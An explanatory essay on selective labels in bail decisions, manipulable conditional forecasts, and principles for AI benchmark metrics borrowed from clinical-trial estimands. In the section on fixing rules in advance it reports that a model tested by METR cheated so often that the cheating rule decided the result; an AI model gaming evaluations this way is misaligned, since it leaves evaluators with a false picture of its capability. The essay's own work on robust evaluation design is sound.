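In the driving examples, somebody sees what happens on every mile. In other fields, the decision under study determines whether anyone sees the outcome. When a judge grants bail, the court later learns whether the defendant came back for trial or committed another crime, but when she refuses it, nobody learns what he would have done. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this the selective labels problem.

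Suppose that 1,000 defendants have the same criminal record, age and charge. Judges release 600 of them, and 120 of those (20%) fail to appear in court. If the judges had released all 1,000, between 120 and 520 (12% to 52%) would have failed to appear.

An analyst could get an exact figure, 20%, by assuming that the 400 jailed defendants would have behaved like the 600 released ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two conditions for exact answers of this kind. The first is overlap, and the second is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether we see the outcome is unrelated to what it would be.

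The second condition is doubtful in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably use information that the records don't fully capture. A judge may see a defendant's family at the hearing, or see him threaten a witness. If she uses such signals well, the defendants she jails are more dangerous than their records suggest, and an algorithm that learns only from released defendants will underestimate the risk of the jailed ones.

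An analyst can also choose an assumption between these extremes. If she assumes that the jailed defendants would have missed court at least as often as the released ones, but no more than twice as often, the overall rate would be between 20% and 28%. She can then check whether her conclusion about an algorithm holds across that range.

### Learning from lenient judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues used these two facts to compare judges with an algorithm, in a method they called contraction. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the method and reports that algorithms outperformed some of the judges.

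Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants and the strict one releases 700. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants are all known. The analyst uses the algorithm to pick the 200 of them who look riskiest, and counts those 200 as if they had gone to jail.

| | Released | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
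| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 119 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm | 700 | 90 |

The algorithm has now released as many people as the strict judge, with 29 fewer failures to appear. The analyst didn't have to guess anyone's behavior. The comparison requires cases to be randomly assigned to judges, because a judge who received easier cases could release more people at the same risk.

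The last row tests the algorithm together with the lenient judge, who had already jailed 100 people, perhaps using information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose the algorithm alone would have released 30 of them and jailed 30 others instead, leaving 670 people with known outcomes, of whom 84 failed to appear. Its total would then be between 84 and 114, still below the strict judge's 119. If it would have released many more of the 100, the upper limit would have passed 119 and the comparison would be undecided. The method also can't test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

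In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on information available at the bail hearing and simulated the results of letting it decide whom to jail. They estimated that it could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear.

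Those figures depend on more assumptions than contraction does. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. If judges had good reasons for jailing them that the records don't show, the estimated gains are too large. The comparison of lenient and strict judges supports the claim that the algorithm ranks defendants by risk better than many judges do, but it can't confirm the exact size of the gains. A judge may also care about harm other than missed court dates, such as violence.

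Lenient judges' decisions provide no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels* argues that such cases are common where experts decide, because experts are trying to predict the outcome that their decision hides. Skilled experts will agree on the most dangerous cases, so overlap fails and the data contain no outcomes for them. The paper proposes that when experts consistently reject a kind of case, the analyst should fill in the bad outcome they evidently expected. This is sensible where experts are reliable, but it makes any mistake they all share impossible to detect. An algorithm that correctly classified some of these defendants as harmless would get a worse score for it.

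### Forecasts about options that nobody chooses

Forecasts can also go unscored because of a decision. A government might ask, "If we adopt policy A, will unemployment fall?" If it rejects the policy, no one can observe the outcome, so the forecast can't be scored. This does little harm if the forecaster can't affect the decision. But people usually ask for such forecasts to help them decide, which lets the forecaster influence which of her forecasts are scored.

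Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products a forecaster says is more likely to make a profit, and will give her the Brier score for that product alone. She knows that product A has a 60% chance and product B only 5%. If she reports this honestly, the company launches A and her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she says 4% for A and 5% for B, the company launches B and her expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so she benefits from steering the company toward the product that will almost certainly fail, because its outcome is easier to predict. The Brier score is strictly proper, but that guarantees that honesty gives her the best expected score only when her forecast doesn't affect which question is scored.

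Paying a forecaster for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, and the organizer uses the market's forecasts to choose. Suppose the market gives product A a 75% chance of success and product B a 30% chance, but one trader knows that the true chances are 80% and 70%. If she corrects both forecasts, the company launches A, and she improves the expected Brier score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. If she instead lowers A to 69% and raises B to 70%, the company launches B, the worse product, and she improves the expected score by 0.4² = 0.16, which makes her expected reward 64 times as large. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the option with the best forecast can fail to reward honesty, whatever scoring rule the market uses.

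Chen and colleagues found a repair in 2011. The company chooses at random, with a high probability for the option that looks best and some probability for every other option. It then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option it chose. If A has probability φ_A and B has φ_B, and S_A and S_B are her expected scores on the two forecasts, her expected total is

φ_A × (S_A / φ_A) + φ_B × (S_B / φ_B) = S_A + S_B

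The probabilities cancel, so she can still influence the choice, but doing so no longer changes her expected score. Her best strategy is therefore to give honest forecasts for both products. Both parts of the repair are necessary, which we can see by changing the first example so that the company picks the product with the lower forecast 5% of the time.

| Expected score (lower is better) | Honest forecasts | Saying 4% for A |
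|---|---|---|
| Always launch the higher forecast | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| Random choice, score not divided | 0.230 | 0.073 |
| Random choice, score divided | 0.288 | 0.601 |

Dividing by the probability is a form of reweighting. B is launched only one time in 20, so each launch of B counts 20 times as much. Every option must therefore have a probability above zero. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) calls this requirement "full support".

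Choosing at random means the company must sometimes do what it believes is a mistake. Launching B 5% of the time lowers its chance of a profit from 60% to 57.25%. Launching B only 1% of the time would lower that chance by about half a percentage point, but the company would then have to multiply the score by 100 whenever it launched B, and a forecaster could lose a year's earnings on one unlikely draw. The company must also follow the draw, because forecasters who suspect it will ignore the result whenever B comes up have the same reason to lie as before. A firm choosing between two web page designs can probably accept these drawbacks, but a government is unlikely to use a lottery to decide whether to go to war or introduce a tax.

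Random choice also helps because even an honest conditional forecast can mislead when the decision depends on circumstances. Central banks usually make large interest rate cuts when the economy is in trouble, so "If the bank makes a large cut, will unemployment rise?" may deserve a high probability even though the cut itself reduces unemployment. A large cut chosen by lottery would not be evidence that the economy is in trouble.

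Some researchers have looked for ways to avoid the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge* considers a lender who asks members of a community which borrowers will repay, and lends to those with the best prospects. A member who doesn't know what the others will report can't be sure who will get a loan. That uncertainty can keep her honest, as the lottery would, even though the lender never deliberately picks a worse borrower.

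*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on an observable proxy for each option's result, so that their scores don't depend on the decision. The organizer can then always choose the option that looks best. But the experts are rewarded for predicting the proxy, so how useful their forecasts are to the organizer depends on how closely the proxy matches the result.

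## What principles should guide the design of a metric?

Suppose a company tests an AI system on 100 cases. The system gets 63 right, gets 7 wrong and declines 20, and the tester excludes the other 10 as invalid. The company could correctly report an accuracy of 90% on the valid cases the system answered, 70% on all valid cases, or 63% on all 100 cases.

| Accuracy | Calculation | Question it answers |
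|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 of the 70 cases answered | If the system gives an answer, how likely is it to be right? |
| 70% | 63 of the 90 valid cases | What share of valid cases can it handle without help? |
| 63% | 63 of all 100 cases | What share of everything that arrives will it get right? |

A doctor reading one of the system's answers needs the 90% figure. A manager deciding how many employees to keep needs one of the lower figures. If invalid cases also occur in everyday work, as unreadable eye photographs do, somebody has to deal with them, so the manager should use 63%. If the ten invalid cases were faults in the test, such as wrong entries in the answer key, the manager should use 70%.

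The choice can also decide which of two systems ranks first. Suppose a rival answers all 90 valid cases and gets 68 right. It scores lower than the first system on cases answered (76% against 90%) but higher on valid cases (76% against 70%). It has 5 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only for a user whose confidence threshold is below 25%.

A tester who chooses a metric after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the figure she wants. The five principles below make that harder. They draw heavily on medical trials, where researchers face a similar choice whenever patients stop taking a drug.

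### Why trials count patients who stop treatment

Imagine a drug that does nothing for a disease but causes nausea. A company randomly assigns 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a placebo. Each group has 80 sturdy patients, of whom 75% recover, and 20 frail ones, of whom 25% recover. The nausea makes all the frail patients in the drug group stop taking their pills.

| Patients who recover | Drug | Placebo |
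|---|---|---|
| Among those who kept taking their pills | 60 of 80 (75%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| Among everyone assigned | 65 of 100 (65%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

If the company counts only the patients who kept taking their pills, a useless drug seems to raise the recovery rate by ten points. Researchers avoid this mistake with intention-to-treat analysis, in which they follow every patient to the end and count each one in her assigned group, whether or not she took the drug. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but dropping patients afterwards can make them different.

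The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common standards for drug trials in many countries. Its *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) introduced the intention-to-treat principle into those standards. Some trials also report results for only the patients who followed the trial's plan, known as the per-protocol set. Permutt (2025), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) giving his own views, calls that analysis "not useful".

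### Deciding what a trial should estimate

A patient may want to know how well a drug works for people who can tolerate it, and an intention-to-treat analysis doesn't measure that because it includes everyone who stopped taking the drug. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also called E9(R1), therefore tells researchers to define exactly what they want to estimate, called the estimand, before they design the trial. The definition covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome, how to summarize it, and how to handle events such as a patient stopping the drug.

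The guideline describes five ways to handle such events. Each has a rough equivalent for forecasts and AI tests.

| ICH's strategy | If a patient stops taking the drug | If a forecaster or AI system doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use her later health anyway | Score whatever answer the user ends up with, such as an employee's |
| Composite | Count stopping as a failure | Count the case as wrong |
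| Hypothetical | Estimate her health if she had continued | Estimate the answer it would have given |
| While on treatment | Use her results up to that point | Score only the days with an active forecast |
| Principal stratum | Study only people who would tolerate the drug | Compare systems only on cases that both would answer |

In the 100-case test, the composite strategy gives 70%. If an employee takes over the 20 declined cases and gets 16 right, the treatment policy strategy gives 79 of 90, or 88%. If the tester instead makes the system answer those 20 cases and it gets 8 right, the hypothetical strategy gives 71 of 90, or 79%.

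ICH lets researchers use different strategies for different events, and it separates these events from missing data. When a patient stops taking a drug, that is information about the drug, and researchers can still measure her health. If she leaves the study, they have to guess how her health changed. In an AI test, a refusal is information about the system, but a crash of the tester's computer usually isn't. ICH recommends recording why patients stop treatment or leave the study, since a patient listed as "lost to follow-up" may have stopped because the drug didn't work.

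### Where the comparison breaks down

Intention-to-treat analysis works because researchers assign patients at random. Nobody assigns questions at random to forecasters on a public platform, so keeping all of a forecaster's questions in her score doesn't make her record comparable with anyone else's. An AI tester can do better than random assignment by giving every system the same questions. Using the same questions also makes some of ICH's harder strategies easy to apply. In an ordinary trial, each patient gets one treatment, so nobody can be sure which placebo patients would have tolerated the drug. A tester can run two systems on every case and see which cases both answer.

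Intention-to-treat analysis deals with bias from patients who drop out of a trial, but it wasn't designed for forecasters who know the scoring rule and can skip any question they like. Patients don't normally quit a trial to improve the drug's results. Their health can also still be measured after they stop taking their pills, whereas a skipped question leaves no forecast to score. The judge has to choose a score for it, and forecasters will respond to that choice.

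Trials also estimate a difference between treatments, and random assignment protects only that estimate from bias. It doesn't make the patients typical of the people who will later take the drug, as Permutt also notes. Typical cases matter even more for a benchmark that reports a single accuracy.

### 1. State the decision and the target population before collecting data

One sentence is often enough to state what a metric estimates. A company might write, "This test estimates what share of our customers' billing questions the system can answer correctly without an employee." That sentence rules out the 90% as the main result before anyone has seen it. ICH likewise recommends that a trial's question determine its data and method of analysis.

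A score designed for one decision is less useful for others. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would help organizations design tests for their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Each organization would learn more about its own problem but would have trouble comparing its results with others'.

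The target population can also change during the test. If customers start asking about a new product, a list of questions drawn up last month no longer represents what they ask. But adding questions halfway through breaks the next principle, so the company should usually finish the planned test and put the new questions in the next version.

### 2. Fix the case list and the treatment of unanswered cases in advance

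Before the test, the tester should write down which cases count and what score a missing answer gets, with a separate rule for each likely cause, such as a refusal, a time limit or a lost connection. Otherwise she can count a timeout against a rival's system but blame the computer when her own system runs out of time.

Planning takes time, and testers will not foresee everything. METR had a rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that the rule largely determined the result. A tester who has to change a rule can report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

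A fixed list also keeps any faulty questions the tester failed to notice. A question with a wrong answer key gives no information about how a system will do on the target population, so sticking to the list can conflict with the purpose of the test. Testers need some way to remove such questions.

### 3. Exclude cases only by a rule that ignores the outcome and the entrant's performance

In the 100-case test, it matters how the tester found the ten invalid cases. Suppose she inspected only the 17 wrong answers and excluded ten of them, which raised accuracy on answered cases from 63 of 80 (79%) to 63 of 70 (90%). Those ten cases may really have been faulty, but so may some of the 63 cases marked right, which she didn't inspect. If she had instead inspected all 100 cases and found ten faulty ones with the same mix of results as the rest, a final score of 63 of 70 would mean that accuracy had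 been 90% before the exclusions too.

A safer rule is to exclude a question only if two reviewers who haven't seen any results agree that it has no single correct answer. But if each review takes half an hour, the reviewers will spend 500 hours between them checking 500 questions.

Ignoring how systems perform also discards evidence about which questions are faulty. When five strong systems all give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key is often wrong, and keeping the question would make the test a worse guide to performance on the target population. The tester can use this evidence without favoring any contestant if the five systems are not in the contest. She can also mix the suspect questions with a random sample of the others before reviewers see them, so that the reviewers don't know which ones are suspect.

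### 4. Make honest participation pay at least as well as skipping

An honest forecaster's expected Brier score on a yes-no question is never above 0.25 (lower is better), so if a blank scores 0.25, she never expects to gain by skipping a question. If a blank scores 0.16, she expects to gain by skipping every question to which she assigns a probability between 20% and 80%. The confidence-threshold score has a similar property for AI systems that can decline to answer.

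One drawback is that people will forecast on subjects they know nothing about, which can make the crowd's average worse. Filling blanks also makes entrants look more alike. If one forecaster beats another by 0.05 on the questions they answer, and both skip the same 60% of the list, the gap over the full list is only 0.02. ICH warns of a similar problem in trials meant to show that two drugs work equally well. If many patients in both groups stop their drug or switch to another, the groups can have similar results even if the drugs differ. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence of equal skill when both forecasters left many blanks.

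This principle can conflict with the purpose of the score. A user who can fall back on a market price or the group's median is better off if weak forecasters stay silent.

### 5. Publish coverage, exclusions and results under other reasonable treatments

If the company in the first example publishes its four counts (63 right, 7 wrong, 20 declined and 10 excluded), readers can calculate whichever accuracy they need. They can also work out what would change the ranking, which trial statisticians call a tipping point analysis. The system has 63 right answers and its rival has 68, so if the system had to answer the 20 declined cases, it would need to get five of them right to tie.

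ICH expects a trial report to give the number and timing of events such as stopping treatment in each group. The report should also say whether researchers planned each analysis in advance, added it before they knew which patients received which treatment, or added it afterwards.

Readers mostly remember one number, and a company that publishes six results can advertise the best. The tester should name the main result in advance. ICH guidance on clinical trials similarly gives the planned main analysis priority over supplementary ones.

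Publishing every excluded question can also spoil a test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that keeps test data hidden from the models' developers. If NIST published every question it excluded, along with its reasons, developers could learn much about the questions that remain. A tester that keeps its questions secret can instead publish the number of exclusions for each reason and let an independent auditor see the questions.

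### What guidance on AI evaluations requires

Official guidance on AI tests contains much less about exclusions than the rules for drug trials do. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The agency took comments on its draft, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

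*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice to outside evaluators who run existing tests. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to say what a test is for before running it, define what it measures and acknowledge what it leaves out. The network considers it best practice to have the experiments reviewed and approved before work on the model begins. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and keep full logs, because average accuracy is not enough on its own.

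The network also tells evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and compute the final score on another. The best of several prompts scores highest partly by luck, as does the best of several models entered on Chatbot Arena, and that part of the score should disappear on new questions. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score, which makes the score less precise. With 100 of 500 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 500 are used.

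This advice doesn't include a rule on exclusions. The network discusses refusals as a problem that evaluators may need to reduce with better prompts or look for in the logs, but it doesn't say whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer or tell evaluators to publish how many cases they excluded. A tester could follow all of the advice and still report only the 90%, leaving the other two figures in her logs.

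The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results carry over to real-world conditions. A tester who leaves out a third of the cases might struggle to show this, but the requirement is too broad to settle which denominator to use.

Even the more specific rules for drug trials have taken years to settle. The FDA issued ICH's 2019 text to companies as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). More than four years later, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, still listed topics that needed clarification.

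### Trying simple strategies on a metric

Before launching a metric, its designer can calculate how well strategies that need no skill would score. If one of them would beat a good forecaster, the metric needs to change.

For example, suppose a set of 100 yes-no questions has ten about events with a 5% chance, 40 about events with a 10% chance and 50 about coin flips, so the base rate is 29.5%. A public reference forecast is always ten percentage points too high, and a skilled forecaster is always five too high. The table compares the forecaster with three simple strategies on four possible metrics. Lower is better except in the column for the lead over the reference.

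| | Average Brier score on answered questions | Average Brier score, blanks count as 0.25 | Average lead over the reference | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecaster | 0.168 | 0.168 | +0.0075 | 5 points |
| Always forecast 29.5% | 0.208 | 0.208 | −0.032 | 0 points |
| Copy the reference | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0 | 10 points |
| Copy the reference on the easiest tenth, skip the rest | 0.058 | 0.231 | 0 | 10 points |

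Two of the four metrics fail. The person who copied ten easy forecasts has the best average Brier score on answered questions, and the person who always gives the base rate has the best calibration, which measures how closely forecasts match the frequency of events. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, although her forecasts are more useful and have a slightly better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

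The other two metrics put the skilled forecaster first, but copying the reference comes second on both. The designer should publish the copier's score next to the results, so that readers can see how much each entrant adds. On ForecastBench's market questions, three quarters of the entries did no better than copying the price they were given. The designer should also check how often luck would reverse the order. In this example, the copier would beat the skilled forecaster only if at least 38 of the 100 events happened, a probability of about 2.5%.

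Checking which strategy scores best on average can miss a metric's weaknesses, because many contests reward only the winner. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions depend on the same election, which two candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% on all 20. A gambler assumes one candidate will win and says 0% or 100% on each. If he is right, his average Brier score over the whole test improves by 0.05, and if he is wrong, it gets worse by 0.15. His expected score is worse than the honest forecaster's, but he has a 50% chance of a lead that few honest forecasters could overcome.

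Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had tried to maximize his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. They recommend testing AI forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one lucky bet can't decide the result. It isn't clear that current AI systems gamble this way, but if a benchmark compares hundreds of systems, the winner may be one that happened to be overconfident in the right direction.

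### When a weaker reward is better

Even a metric that passes these checks covers only part of what its user wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when an employer rewards the part she can measure. Their examples include paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that this would lead teachers to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

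In the economists' model, a worker divides her effort between tasks. She will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and she finds an hour on one task as hard as an hour on another. If her employer pays a bonus for only one task, she has no reason to spend any time on the others.

Suppose a forecaster on a fixed wage is willing to work ten hours a week, five on her forecasts, which the platform scores, and five on explaining her reasoning, which it doesn't. Assume that the value of her work to the platform is the hours on forecasts multiplied by the hours on explanations, so it is 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus for accuracy, she might work 12 hours, all of them on forecasts, and the value would be 12 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero in a case like this, where the unmeasured task is essential.

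Usually the conflict is less extreme. If the measurement is exact, or the worker doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best bonus comes down to

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and d is how many unmeasured hours each additional measured hour displaces. Say that B₁ is $60 and B₂ is $50. If measured work displaces nothing, the bonus should be the full $60 an hour. If each measured hour displaces half an hour of the other task, it should be $35, and if it displaces a whole hour, only $10. The two tasks can also help each other. If an hour of forecasting makes the forecaster want to write half an hour more of explanation, d is −0.5 and the bonus should rise to $85. When the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero in all these cases.

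A surgeon's published death rate measures how her patients do, but not whether she accepts sicker patients. Rewarding low death rates less would reduce the pressure on surgeons to turn these patients away, but also the pressure to improve.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also limit what workers may do instead of the rewarded task. If a forecasting contest requires everyone to answer every question, nobody can gain by skipping the hard ones, and the organizer can safely offer a larger prize for accuracy. An employer can also divide the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another person the rest.

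The argument for weak rewards assumes that people will do useful work without a bonus. This is plausible for teachers and for volunteers on a forecasting site, but less so for someone who dislikes the job. The argument also assumes that the metric's designer controls the reward. A company with the best score on a popular benchmark gains customers and investors, and the people who run the benchmark can't make that reward smaller. They can only measure more of what users care about, or make it harder to raise the score by neglecting the rest.

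### The case for simple metrics

Most corrections for selection make a score more complicated, which makes it harder to check and easier to manipulate. If a tester publishes a list of cases and the result of each, anyone can count the right answers in a few minutes. Adjusting for difficulty takes a statistical model, and the analyst has to choose the model, the reference forecast and the weights. With five choices and two reasonable options for each, there are 32 possible scores. If each choice moves the score up or down by one point, an analyst who tries all 32 can report a score five points above the middle value without making any error that a reader could detect.

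ICH also sees an advantage in estimates that need few assumptions. If researchers can't reliably estimate the effect that interests them most, they may do better with a simpler one, such as the effect on everyone assigned to the drug. ICH recommends that they still report the estimate of more interest, along with its limitations. An AI tester could likewise report the unadjusted count as the main result and the adjusted score second.

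A simple metric is hard to manipulate only if the entrant can't change the denominator. With accuracy on answered cases, the entrant can change it by choosing which cases to answer. The share of right answers on a fixed list is safer. A user for whom errors are harmful can subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, and anyone can still check the score by hand.

A plain count of outcomes is fair only if everyone gets the same cases. AI testers can usually arrange this, but hospitals can't send the same patient to two surgeons, and a robotaxi and a human driver never drive exactly the same miles. In those fields a plain count can rank the worse performer first, so analysts have to adjust for the mix of cases. They can limit their own freedom in choosing the adjustment by publishing the method before they see the results.
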